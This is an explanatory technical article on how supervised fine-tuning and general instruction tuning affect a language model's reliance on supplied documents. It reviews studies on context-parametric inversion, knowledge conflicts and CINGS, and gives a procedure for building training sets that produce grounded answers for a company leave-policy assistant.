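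A habit is enough for some uses. Tilbury Pumps, for example, wants its leave assistant to keep to the policy all the time. Control matters when the same model also has to draft emails or answer general questions, or when different departments need different rules.

Even a well-matched pair doesn't guarantee that the model learns what the instruction means. The prompts above also differ in length, so a model could learn to decline whenever the prompt is long. It could also learn to react to one exact phrase and miss a paraphrase. It helps to vary the wording and to give both items instructions of similar length.

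In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of this second kind. A prompt might contain the false statement that the capital of France is London and ask what the capital is. The target answer was London when the instruction was "Only listen to the context" and Paris when it was "Ignore the context". They counted a model as correct on a pair only if it answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero.

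After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 85% and 95%. They also improved on test sets unlike the training data. This is good evidence that paired training can teach a model to follow an instruction. However, the task only involves choosing between two short answers, so it doesn't test whether a model can decline to answer or whether it adds unsupported details to a longer reply.

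### FLAN, InstructGPT and LIMA

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing datasets, which they had rewritten as instructions. They called this instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN. They then tested FLAN on types of task it had not been trained on. Without any examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The number of training datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions were all important.

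Ouyang and colleagues used requests that were closer to what people ask for in practice. About 40 contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, mostly in English, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In roughly 70% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting model to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million FLAN examples.

The researchers then added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict the rankings. They then trained the SFT model further to produce replies that the separate model scored highly. The final model, InstructGPT, could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data.

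#### The rate of made-up information

The contractors also checked replies for made-up information on tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, such as summaries. OpenAI's post gives these rates, combined across model sizes:

| Model | Replies with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| After SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT, after reinforcement learning | 17.2% |

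The last step therefore raised the rate to more than twice that of the SFT model. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17.2%, which would make the rise larger. Neither publication explains why the figures differ. Both compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 in the text, so a reader could easily conclude that each stage of training reduced the problem.

One possible cause of the gap is that the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training but asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If people prefer fuller replies when they rank for helpfulness, reinforcement learning will encourage extra detail, some of it unsupported. Length may also explain part of the gap, since Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or degenerate replies in a separate test of toxic language.

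The large fall after SFT probably did not take many grounded examples. Summaries, extraction tasks and questions about a supplied text made up 8.7% of a related set of prompts. If the SFT set had the same mix, it contained about 1,100 of them.

#### Habit and control in the same models

Another of the tests shows habit and control separately. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with and without an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The prompts contained no document. Their results give the share of replies that were true and the share that were both true and informative. Subtracting one from the other gives the share that were true but uninformative, which should consist largely of refusals. These are the figures for the models with 175 billion parameters:

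| Model | Without the instruction | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.3% | 19.6% | 16.3 points |
| After SFT | 24.4% | 64.6% | 40.2 points |
| InstructGPT | 2.3% | 29.5% | 27.2 points |

SFT made the model decline more often even when it wasn't instructed to (habit), and made the instruction's effect about two and a half times as large (control). Reinforcement learning then removed almost all of the habit but kept more than half of the control. SFT improved control, but the SFT model gave fewer answers that were both true and informative when given the instruction (20.6% instead of 27.1%).

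#### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) reduced the training set to 1,000 prompts and replies. The prompts were deliberately diverse, while the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant. The paper's "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

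### Whether SFT adds an ability or brings one out

OpenAI had already described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 had but that were hard to reach with prompts. The small amount of computing it took is consistent with that description. SFT on the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports large gains in reasoning from SFT on 1,000 samples and attributes them to an ability that the base model already had. It goes further and argues that no later training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. But a large gain from so little data could also mean that the base model had only part of the ability and the rest was easy to learn.

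In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the question measurable by looking for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score on a task. The program can use the model's weights without counting them towards its length, but any prompt, training data or new weights it adds do count. If a very short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model.

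Very short programs were often enough. On school maths problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any adaptation, but a program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. On a test of following instructions, programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes got the best scores the researchers could reach with any of the base models. After the developers' own further training, which includes SFT, program length beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. On this account, SFT makes an existing but hard-to-reach ability easy to use.

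Some of the same study's results support the opposing view. The best instruction-following score the researchers could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 49.6% before the later training and 70.5% after it. If that training had only brought out abilities the base model already had, a good enough program should have reached 70.5% from the base model too. Such a program may exist without the researchers having found it, since their method only gives an upper limit on the length needed. A simpler explanation is that the later training included the training data for these tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

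Other critics focus on how performance grows with data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. Similarly, in its own experiments with OLMo 2 1B, a little SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should be about how little is needed to reach a good score, not the highest possible score.

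Researchers also disagree about where in the model the change happens. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed only that simple methods work to some degree. It counts a change as superficial if adjusting the model's final output layer can reproduce it, and finds that reasoning tasks need more than that. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that gains correlated most strongly with weight changes in the middle layers. So SFT seems to do more than adjust wording in the final layer. But changes deep in a model could still adjust an existing ability, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict "superficial" to the output layer.

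The experiment by Minder and colleagues is the most relevant to grounding. In each fine-tuned model, they found a single direction in one layer's activity that encoded whether the model would follow the context or its parametric knowledge. Shifting the activity along this direction switched the answer. The same direction also worked in the corresponding base models, which had not been trained on the pairs. SFT apparently connected the instruction to a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

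That result makes the "brings out" view quite convincing for the choice between a document's answer and the model's own. It is much weaker evidence for recognising that a policy is for the wrong year or that a rule is missing, which is closer to the reasoning tasks where more data kept helping. A team can test how much more data helps its own model by training on, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items and plotting each kind of error separately. The number of invented carry-over rules may stop falling after a few hundred items while the number of misread conditions keeps falling.

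### What SFT does not do

SFT makes the trained response more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose training raises the probability of starting with "I can't tell" from 20% to 98% on unanswerable questions. If the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, about 200 of every 10,000 replies to such questions will still start some other way. Always picking the most likely token would prevent those errors, but the system would then fail every time on any question where the wrong token is the most likely.

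Training also removes the remaining errors slowly. Once the target token's probability reaches 98%, the slope for its score is only 0.02 in size, compared with 0.8 at the start, so each further example pushes the score 40 times less. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

A low loss doesn't show that replies are grounded, because the loss gives every token in the reply the same weight. In "Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid leave", replacing "Full-time" with "All" misstates the policy, but the other tokens can still have a very low loss. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models' loss on held-out data stopped improving after one pass through the training set, yet people preferred the replies of models trained for longer. Anyone tuning for grounding therefore needs to count ungrounded claims in the replies the model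 generates.

During SFT, the model also predicts each token after a correct beginning, since $y_{<t}$ comes from the target reply. In use, it continues from tokens it generated itself. If it starts with "Yes," when asked about carrying days over, it must continue from a beginning that its training replies never covered, and "up to five days" is a natural continuation.

SFT is also not a good way to put facts into a model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar texts can encourage a model to state false facts. They studied whether a model's statements were true, not whether a document supported them, but a similar problem could easily arise with grounding. If a target reply says "23 days, plus public holidays" and the policy never mentions public holidays, training rewards the model for adding information that isn't in its context.

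A model can learn to follow instructions in general and still follow a particular one badly. InstructGPT did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, and a strict grounding instruction contains at least four or five. It also tended to accept false premises, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. As general instruction tuning continues, it can reduce a model's reliance on context, so the model may get worse at keeping to its document even as it gets better at following most instructions.

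## Why general instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the supplied text

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that models' reliance on the supplied text rose early in instruction tuning and then fell, even though the models kept improving on standard tests. They call this pattern context-parametric inversion. The decline is surprising because general instruction sets contain many items whose replies depend on a supplied text, so tuning on them should teach a model to use that text.

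### How context reliance rose and fell

The researchers fine-tuned three open base models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, on general instruction sets called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 training steps, they tested the model on three kinds of conflict:

| Test | Source of the conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A program swapped details in the lives of 500 real people | A person gets credit for someone else's work |
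| World facts | ChatGPT wrote passages about invented events, with 400 questions | After an earthquake in 2030, Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat |
| Quotes | An instruction asks for a change to a well-known saying | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" |

When Llama2-7B was tuned on TULU, the share of replies containing the answer that the text or instruction called for rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the world facts alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The same rise and fall appeared across all three model families and all three instruction sets, and the peak often came well before the model had seen the whole training set once.

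Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One of them, SQuAD, asks questions about a supplied passage, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model can answer correctly from memory without relying on the passage. A team that keeps the version with the best benchmark scores may therefore choose one that has already lost much of its context reliance.

In this case, tuning undid most of an early gain, but the final 35% is still slightly above the base model's 30%. Comparing only the base model with the finished one would not have shown the early gain or the later loss.

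### Explanations that failed

Goyal and colleagues tested several simpler explanations, mostly with Llama2-7B and Alpaca. One was that tuning taught the model more facts, which then overrode the documents. To test this, they removed the Alpaca items that name a country or its capital, about 5% of the total, and tested the model on documents with false capitals, such as Lyon for France. The model's reliance on the documents still rose and then fell.

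Training on only the Alpaca items that include a text to read, about 30% of the dataset, led to the same fall, as did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. So a shortage of such items in Alpaca doesn't seem to be the cause. The pattern doesn't look like overfitting or general forgetting either, because the peak came early and benchmark scores kept rising.

The fall nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the quarter of Alpaca's items whose replies the model could best predict without the context. With the same filter on SQuAD, there was no fall. The smaller training set probably doesn't explain this, because cutting Alpaca to the 30% of items with a text hadn't prevented the fall. However, benchmark scores were lower with the filter than with the full set.

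Reliance on the supplied text still dropped in much the same way when the researchers added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the test prompts for Llama2-7B tuned on TULU. Other wordings gave similar results. This is consistent with the finding that strict wording made GPT-4 follow documents more often, because an instruction can raise reliance at every stage of training without preventing the decline. But a team can't count on a grounding instruction to reverse the effect of the tuning data.

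### Why items the model already knows cause the fall

The filter separated two kinds of training item. In a context-critical item, the model needs the text to produce the reply, such as a table of scores for ranking players. In a non-context-critical item, it can produce most of the reply without the text, as when it is given an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asked which country he plays for. For a leave assistant, "How many days do staff get?" is context-critical because the number varies between companies. "Who approves leave?" is non-context-critical if the policy's answer is the line manager, which the model could guess.

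The second kind also includes replies that become predictable partway through. If the text names a country and the request is for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the text to choose the first player. It can then infer the country from that player when listing the others.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the balance between the two kinds can change. During SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token.

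| Stage | Items that need the context | Items the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $p = 0.05$, push $0.95$ | $p = 0.5$, push $0.5$ |
| Later | $p = 0.95$, push $0.05$ | $p = 0.7$, push $0.3$ |

Early in training, the items that need the context affect the model's weights almost twice as much as the items it already knows, and the model can get them right only by using the text. Later, the model gets these items right and they have little effect, while the known items have six times as much effect as they do. On the known items, the text and the model's memory support the same reply, so training can raise $p$ by strengthening the model's use of either one, and memory is often more useful.

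The training loss gives no warning of this, because the items that need the context have no remembered answer to compete with the text. A knowledge conflict does have one. Suppose the text gives its answer a score of 3, and memory gives a different answer a score of $m$. The probability of the text's answer is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m-3}}.$$

If training on known items raises $m$ from 1 to 4, this probability falls from 88% to 27%. The model still answers both kinds of training items correctly, and the change shows up only in a test with conflicts.

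Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a toy model with one layer and one attention head, a single unit of the attention calculation. Its inputs are triples such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". Under their assumptions, the first training step shifts attention towards the context, and the next shifts it back towards the subject of the question. Adding items that require only a known fact strengthens the shift towards the subject. Training also makes the model memorise the answers to items that originally needed the context, so these become known items too. This suggests that repeated passes through the same data could make the problem worse.

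The proof covers only two training steps and assumes that at least half of the items with a context need it. In Llama2-7B, attention to the context did rise and then fall during tuning on Alpaca, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in answers. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the data used to tune real models, and the fall in reliance on the context largely went away.

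### Repairs and their limits

Filtering out known items requires a training set that stores the context separately from the question, and many don't. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other fixes.

The researchers first added items whose documents contradict the model's memory, so that relying on memory gives the wrong reply. With Alpaca, these additions came to 10% of the original set. They clearly improved reliance on the altered biographies, which they closely resemble, but did not help with the quotes. Accuracy on SQuAD also fell from 76% to 62%, which the researchers attribute to such items discouraging answers that agree with the facts. The model may have learned to avoid its own answer instead of following the document. With TULU, the additions were only 1% of the set. SQuAD accuracy barely changed, but reliance still declined about as much as it had without them.

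The other repair was to train only the weights that control attention (the "query" and "key" matrices) and leave alone those more likely to store facts. This improved reliance on the supplied text for the world facts but not for the biographies or quotes, and it can lower benchmark scores.

Later work has still tried changing the data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds counterfactual items to its training for retrieval-augmented generation for this reason. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with context attend more to the supplied knowledge and ground their answers better. The weaker reliance on supplied text therefore seems to come from what the training data contains, and instruction tuning need not cause it.

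### Missing a sentence hidden in a long text

A model can also get worse at using a text that doesn't contradict what it knows. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answered. They measured the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the reply, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

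The researchers compared eight open base models, ranging from 7 to 27 billion parameters, to their developers' instruction-tuned versions. In six of the eight pairs, the tuned version recalled fewer of the key words when prompted in its usual chat template. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%, and the others ranged from less than 1 percentage point to about 7. Without the template, the model with the largest drop recalled 99.3% of the key words.

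The tuned models could still find the sentence, but less reliably when the template marked the text as coming from a user. With the template, all of them also put less attention on the user's text and more on the beginning of their own reply. Lower attention seems to explain only part of the drop in recall. Increasing Llama-2-13B-Chat's attention to the user's text raised its recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it reached without the template.

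#### How rare context-dependent items are

Wang and colleagues suspected that the tuning data was responsible, and used attention to estimate how much each reply depends on the user's text. For a reply $Y$ and all the user's text so far, $X$, their score is

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_h \sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{Att}_h(y,x),$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to token $x$ when the model processes token $y$. They calculated it in one middle layer of a small model. A score of 0.6 means that, on average over the reply, the head most focused on the user's text spent 60% of its attention there.

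| Instruction set | Share of items scoring above 0.6 |
|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10% |
| UltraChat-200K | 18% |
| WizardLM-70K | 23% |

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but at 0.5 context-dependent items still make up only 14% to 34%. The score doesn't directly measure what the model knows, so these figures can't be compared with the proportions in the toy model. They suggest that most items in common instruction sets give a model little practice at relying on a supplied text.

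#### What the indicator token recovered

As a remedy, the researchers marked the context-dependent items, those that scored above 0.6, with a special token at the end of the user's message, then fine-tuned models as usual. In use, whoever runs the system adds the same token to any question that the model should answer from the text. The token works much like a grounding instruction learned from examples, because in training it appears only where the reply depends heavily on the text.

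They tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with each of the three instruction sets. Recall of the hidden sentence improved in six of the nine combinations, stayed at 100% in two and fell slightly in one. The largest gain was for Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, from 33.8% to 70.1%. SQuAD scores rose in all nine, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation where GPT-4 rates replies out of 10, the score of Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT fell from 6.5 to 5.7 with the token present. Scores also fell in two other combinations but rose in the remaining six. Wang and colleagues warn that the token can pick up other features of the marked items, such as their style, especially when there are few of them. They didn't test it on knowledge conflicts or unanswerable questions, so it may do little to stop invented carry-over rules.

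### The case for useful scepticism

Some researchers view the change more favourably. If a text claims that Messi plays basketball, a model that answers "football" is arguably behaving well. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of small models, each a base model and the developer's tuned version. The models saw the same false facts in two forms. The terse form was a single sentence, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The coherent form was a short passage with supporting detail, such as Messi's supposed career in the NBA.

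The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, in the base version and then in the tuned one.

| Model | Terse statement | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

The drop is very large for terse statements and small or nearly absent for passages. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning made the models less likely to follow unsupported contradictions but didn't make them ignore context in general. They add that this could hurt a system whose documents state correct information briefly. Rule 2 of the Tilbury policy is an example, since it states in one short sentence that the payroll office approves leave.

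They also found that largely the same attention heads determine whether a model uses the text or its memory before and after tuning. In the base models, suppressing the five heads that contributed most to following the text reduced the rate of following it by 31 to 83 points, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect. This fits the hidden-sentence results, where the tuned models could still use the text but did so less.

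The table's comparison of the two forms is not fully controlled. The coherent passages repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, so repetition or format may explain part of the difference. The researchers also ran the tuned models without a chat template, which had a large effect in the hidden-sentence test. A developer's tuned version has usually had further training besides SFT, so the drop may not be due to SFT alone.

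#### How the wording of a claim matters

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of wordings in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, from "Remember that London is the capital of France" to "My brother believes the capital of France is London". A model counted as following the claim only if it accepted the false fact and rejected the true one in separate yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts.

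Claims phrased as commands, in formal wording or with appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, while weak claims with "might" and reports of someone's belief were among the least. Tuned models generally followed the claims less than base models did, which fits the sceptical reading, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more than its base version on average.

Some of the wordings also don't assert the false fact. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" gives no reason to think that London is the capital of France. A tuned model that rejects the false fact here may simply have understood the sentence better. The rules in a leave policy are plain statements or commands, so the results for hedged claims are weak evidence of how a model will treat those rules.

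#### Copying from the context

Part of a base model's high context reliance may be copying. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to words that appeared in its context, relevant or not. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to whole sentences and measured its effect on answers. For example, they put either "Paris is part of France" or "Tokyo is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

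| Model | No statement | True, other subject | False, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The statement about Paris is true but irrelevant to Tokyo. It still badly damaged the answers of two of the base models, while the tuned models mostly ignored it. Ignoring irrelevant text also helps grounding, because a leave assistant shouldn't give last year's allowance just because an old policy is in the prompt.

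Liu and Chu count "Japan" as correct even after the false statement about Tokyo. In a test of grounding, the correct answer would be "France", so the tuned models' higher scores in the last column mostly reflect failures to follow the text.

Tuning seems to have changed the models' answers much more than their underlying tendency to favor text in the prompt. In both versions of Llama, including a sentence in the prompt made each of that sentence's tokens roughly eight times as likely on average. Turning off 2% to 4% of the attention heads about halved this effect across the six models.

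This suggests a third explanation for the results with terse statements. Given the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", a model is very likely to copy the first sentence. Some of the drop after tuning may therefore come from less copying, with no change in how much the model relies on its context for facts. This can't easily explain the fall in the earlier study by Goyal and colleagues, however, because reliance first rose during the same training.

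### Observations that would separate the readings

The two main readings predict different results in several situations. Some of the evidence already exists:

| Situation | If tuning weakened use of the text | If tuning taught scepticism | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text contains nothing to doubt | Performance falls | No fall | Recall of the hidden sentence fell in six of eight pairs, and performance on the quotes fell after its peak |
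| The same claim comes with better support | Little recovery | Reliance recovers | Reliance was nearly complete for coherent passages, but these also repeated the claim |
| The prompt says to answer only from the text | The fall remains | The fall shrinks or disappears | The fall remained in Llama2-7B |

The results on quotes are especially hard to explain as scepticism, because a request to end a saying with "heavy" makes no false claim for a model to doubt. The world-facts results are also hard to explain this way, because ChatGPT wrote those passages to be coherent and reliance on them still fell from its peak. However, these results come from older models and small academic training runs, while the evidence for scepticism comes mostly from newer models.

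Both effects could occur in the same model. Tuning could make it less likely to copy a stray sentence, more likely to reject an unsupported contradiction, and slightly worse at finding a detail in a long document. A single rate of context reliance would combine these changes.

Results from large commercial models complicate both readings. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, most of these models readily adopted a false claim given in a single sentence, so tuning had not left them generally sceptical of short statements. The effect of general SFT is hard to isolate, though, because these models have had far more training than that, and outsiders can't test the base versions of most of them.

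Tests with only false statements can't show whether a model's scepticism is useful. A true statement can also contradict what the model learned, for example when a law or a company rule has changed, and the model could reject it for the same reason it rejects a false one. A fair test would include true updates and count how many the model rejects.

A more decisive experiment would save versions of one recent model throughout its tuning and test each with its normal chat template. The test texts would contain true updates and false claims, with and without supporting evidence, matched for length and number of repetitions. Half of the prompts would include an instruction to report the text's claims, whether or not they are true. If reliance on the text fell only for unsupported claims and the instruction restored it, scepticism would be the better explanation. If reliance also fell for well-supported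 claims and the instruction made no difference, tuning would have weakened the model's use of the text itself.

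## Building a training set for grounded answers

General instruction tuning can weaken a model's reliance on supplied text, largely because many training items don't need that text. A team that fine-tunes for grounding therefore has to choose its items deliberately. The procedure has seven steps, and each prevents a fault that a suitable test can reveal:

| Step | What goes wrong without it | How the fault appears in tests |
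|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose questions that the model can't answer from memory | The model can learn the replies without reading the document | Good scores on ordinary documents, poor ones in knowledge conflicts |
| 2. Add counterfactual contexts, near-miss passages and unanswerable questions | The model learns that any text on the topic contains the answer | It takes 21 days from the 2023 policy and invents carry-over rules |
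| 3. Vary the wording of the grounding instruction | The model reacts to one phrase | Ungrounded claims return when somebody rewords the prompt |
| 4. Include items without the instruction, with different targets | Grounding becomes a fixed habit | Replies are the same with and without the instruction |
| 5. Write or generate the targets from the document alone | Writers add what they know about the subject | Replies are correct but contain extra details |
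| 6. Remove every target claim that the document doesn't support | The model learns to add such claims | The error rate stops falling, however many items the team adds |
| 7. Hold out whole domains for testing | The model learns one type of document | A large gain on leave policies, almost none on contracts |

### Choosing questions that need the document

To find out whether a question needs the document, the team can ask the model the question several times without the document and drop it if the answers are mostly right. This check misses longer replies that become predictable partway through. For a more thorough check, the team can measure how probable the target reply is without the document, using the same average of token probabilities that Wu and colleagues used for GPT-4's confidence. Goyal and colleagues used a similar filter to prevent most of the fall in context reliance.

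The rules of an invented company pass this check at first. But if every training document gives an allowance of 23 days, the model will learn the number after a few passes through the data and no longer need the policy. The team should make many versions of the policy, with 19, 26 or 31 days and with different people approving requests. This also helps when the real allowance changes, because the model won't have memorised the old one.

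### What training with the document adds

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) measured how much it helps to include the relevant text in training. The method, CINGS, used 29,000 items from the training data of Self-RAG, an earlier system that taught a model to criticise its own replies. Ordinary instruction tuning trained the model on each request and its reply. CINGS used the same pairs but placed a relevant passage inside the reply, directly before the text it supports, and excluded the passage's tokens from the loss. In one item, the request is for a fact about recycling, the passage describes recycling in the European Union, and the sentence after it gives the amount of plastic that Europe recycled in 2018.

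The researchers trained each of three base models once with ordinary tuning and once with CINGS, then tested them on 11 sets of questions with accompanying documents. In one set, NQ Conflict, the documents support altered answers. The table gives the scores for the two methods in that order.

| Base model | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
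| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

The average gain was 5.5 points, but scores fell in 5 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset, once by nearly 10 points. On Llama 2 7B, CINGS also beat the released Self-RAG model (average 54.0) and a method that trains models to prefer factual replies (average 52.5). Lee and colleagues, in the related paper *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found gains of about 5 points for Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tuned these models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

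For almost all of these scores, a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer, so "23 days, plus public holidays" would pass. The gains are good evidence that the models made more use of their documents, but much weaker evidence that they added fewer unsupported claims.

The position of the passage hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.2 with the passage in the prompt and 61.5 with it in the reply, so a team can leave the document where its assistant normally receives it. Masking the passage out of the loss mattered far more. When Lee and colleagues included the passage's tokens in the loss, the averages fell to 50.3 and 55.9. The scores in the CINGS paper imply 59.2 for the passage in the reply, and neither paper explains the discrepancy, but masking did better in both cases. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict the passage stores the contents in its weights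 instead of learning to look them up.

#### Questions without a document

When the researchers withheld the documents, the CINGS models did no better than the ordinarily tuned ones and often did worse, though both papers show this only in charts. Their explanation is that a model that always has the passage during training rarely needs its own knowledge and gradually loses some of it. Training with passages also raised the share of reply tokens that attended most strongly to the document, from 23.6% with ordinary tuning to 60.6%.

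The Tilbury assistant always has the policy, so it would lose little. For a model that must also answer general questions, Lee and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and gave 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the items a passage. The 50% mix gave the best balance. Training two models and choosing between them based on whether a document was present did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for a single mixed model.

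### Altered facts

The CINGS researchers also made 29,000 items with counterfactual contexts for $77.83. GPT-4o first wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, except that for true-or-false questions the wrong answer was the opposite of the original. It then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words that supported the wrong answer and never mentioned the right one. A fresh session of GPT-4o then chose which of the two answers the passage supported. The researchers kept an item only if that session chose the wrong answer, which happened more than 95% of the time.

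A training set made up entirely of these items worked badly, though. Llama 2 7B averaged 59.2 after training on the original items but 53.6 on the altered ones, barely above the 52.9 from ordinary tuning without passages. Even on NQ Conflict, where altered items should help most, they led to a score of 62.6 against 75.1 for the originals. A third set, about invented entities that the model could not have known, did worst of all, at 47.1. (That is the average of the published scores, although the paper's text gives 49.1.)

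These results seem to contradict the advice to choose questions that the model can't answer from memory, and the researchers conclude that the method works best on facts the model already has. But the three sets differed in other ways too. The original passages came from real web text, as did most of the test documents, while GPT-4o wrote the passages in the other two sets. A model can also be familiar with a fact and still be unable to produce the target reply unaided.

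It seems sensible to draw most items from real documents, choose questions that can't be answered without the text, and keep altered contexts to a minority. In one of the tests by Goyal and colleagues, even a small share of altered contexts lowered accuracy on ordinary passages, so the team should track the model's accuracy on unaltered documents as well as on those that conflict with its prior knowledge.

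### Near-miss passages

The CINGS training items contained only relevant passages. In tests, CINGS's advantage over ordinary tuning shrank as the number of retrieved documents rose towards 20. The researchers suspect that a model that relies heavily on its context is easily misled when some of it is irrelevant. Irrelevant passages affect other models too. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when the researchers added passages that resembled the question but didn't help answer it.

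In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained models to ignore distractors, which are retrieved documents that don't help answer the question. Each training question came with several documents, some of them distractors. The target answers contained step-by-step reasoning and quoted the relevant document word for word. The researchers report consistent improvements on biomedical questions, questions that combine several articles, and questions about programming interfaces.

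*A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that some RAFT items contain only distractors, which forces the model to answer from its own knowledge. This doesn't suit a strictly grounded assistant, so for Tilbury Pumps the target for these items needs to be an abstention. Otherwise, fine-tuning would train the model to do what the grounding instruction forbids.

The distractors also have to be hard. If every unanswerable question comes with a document on an unrelated topic, such as pump maintenance, the model can learn to decline only when the topic is wrong. It will then still invent a carry-over rule when given a leave policy that lacks one. Better distractors are last year's policy, another company's policy, and the right policy with the relevant rule deleted.

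### The share of unanswerable questions

The share of unanswerable items in the training set influences how readily the model declines to answer. The model learns this share during SFT, so if half the items are unanswerable, it will treat a question it is unsure about as if half of all questions had no answer.

Let $u$ be the share of real questions that the documents don't answer, and let an ungrounded answer be $w$ times as harmful as a needless refusal. A reasonable first guess for the training share $q$ comes from

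$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If 10% of real questions are unanswerable and $w$ is 5, the right side is $5/9$ and $q$ is about 36%.

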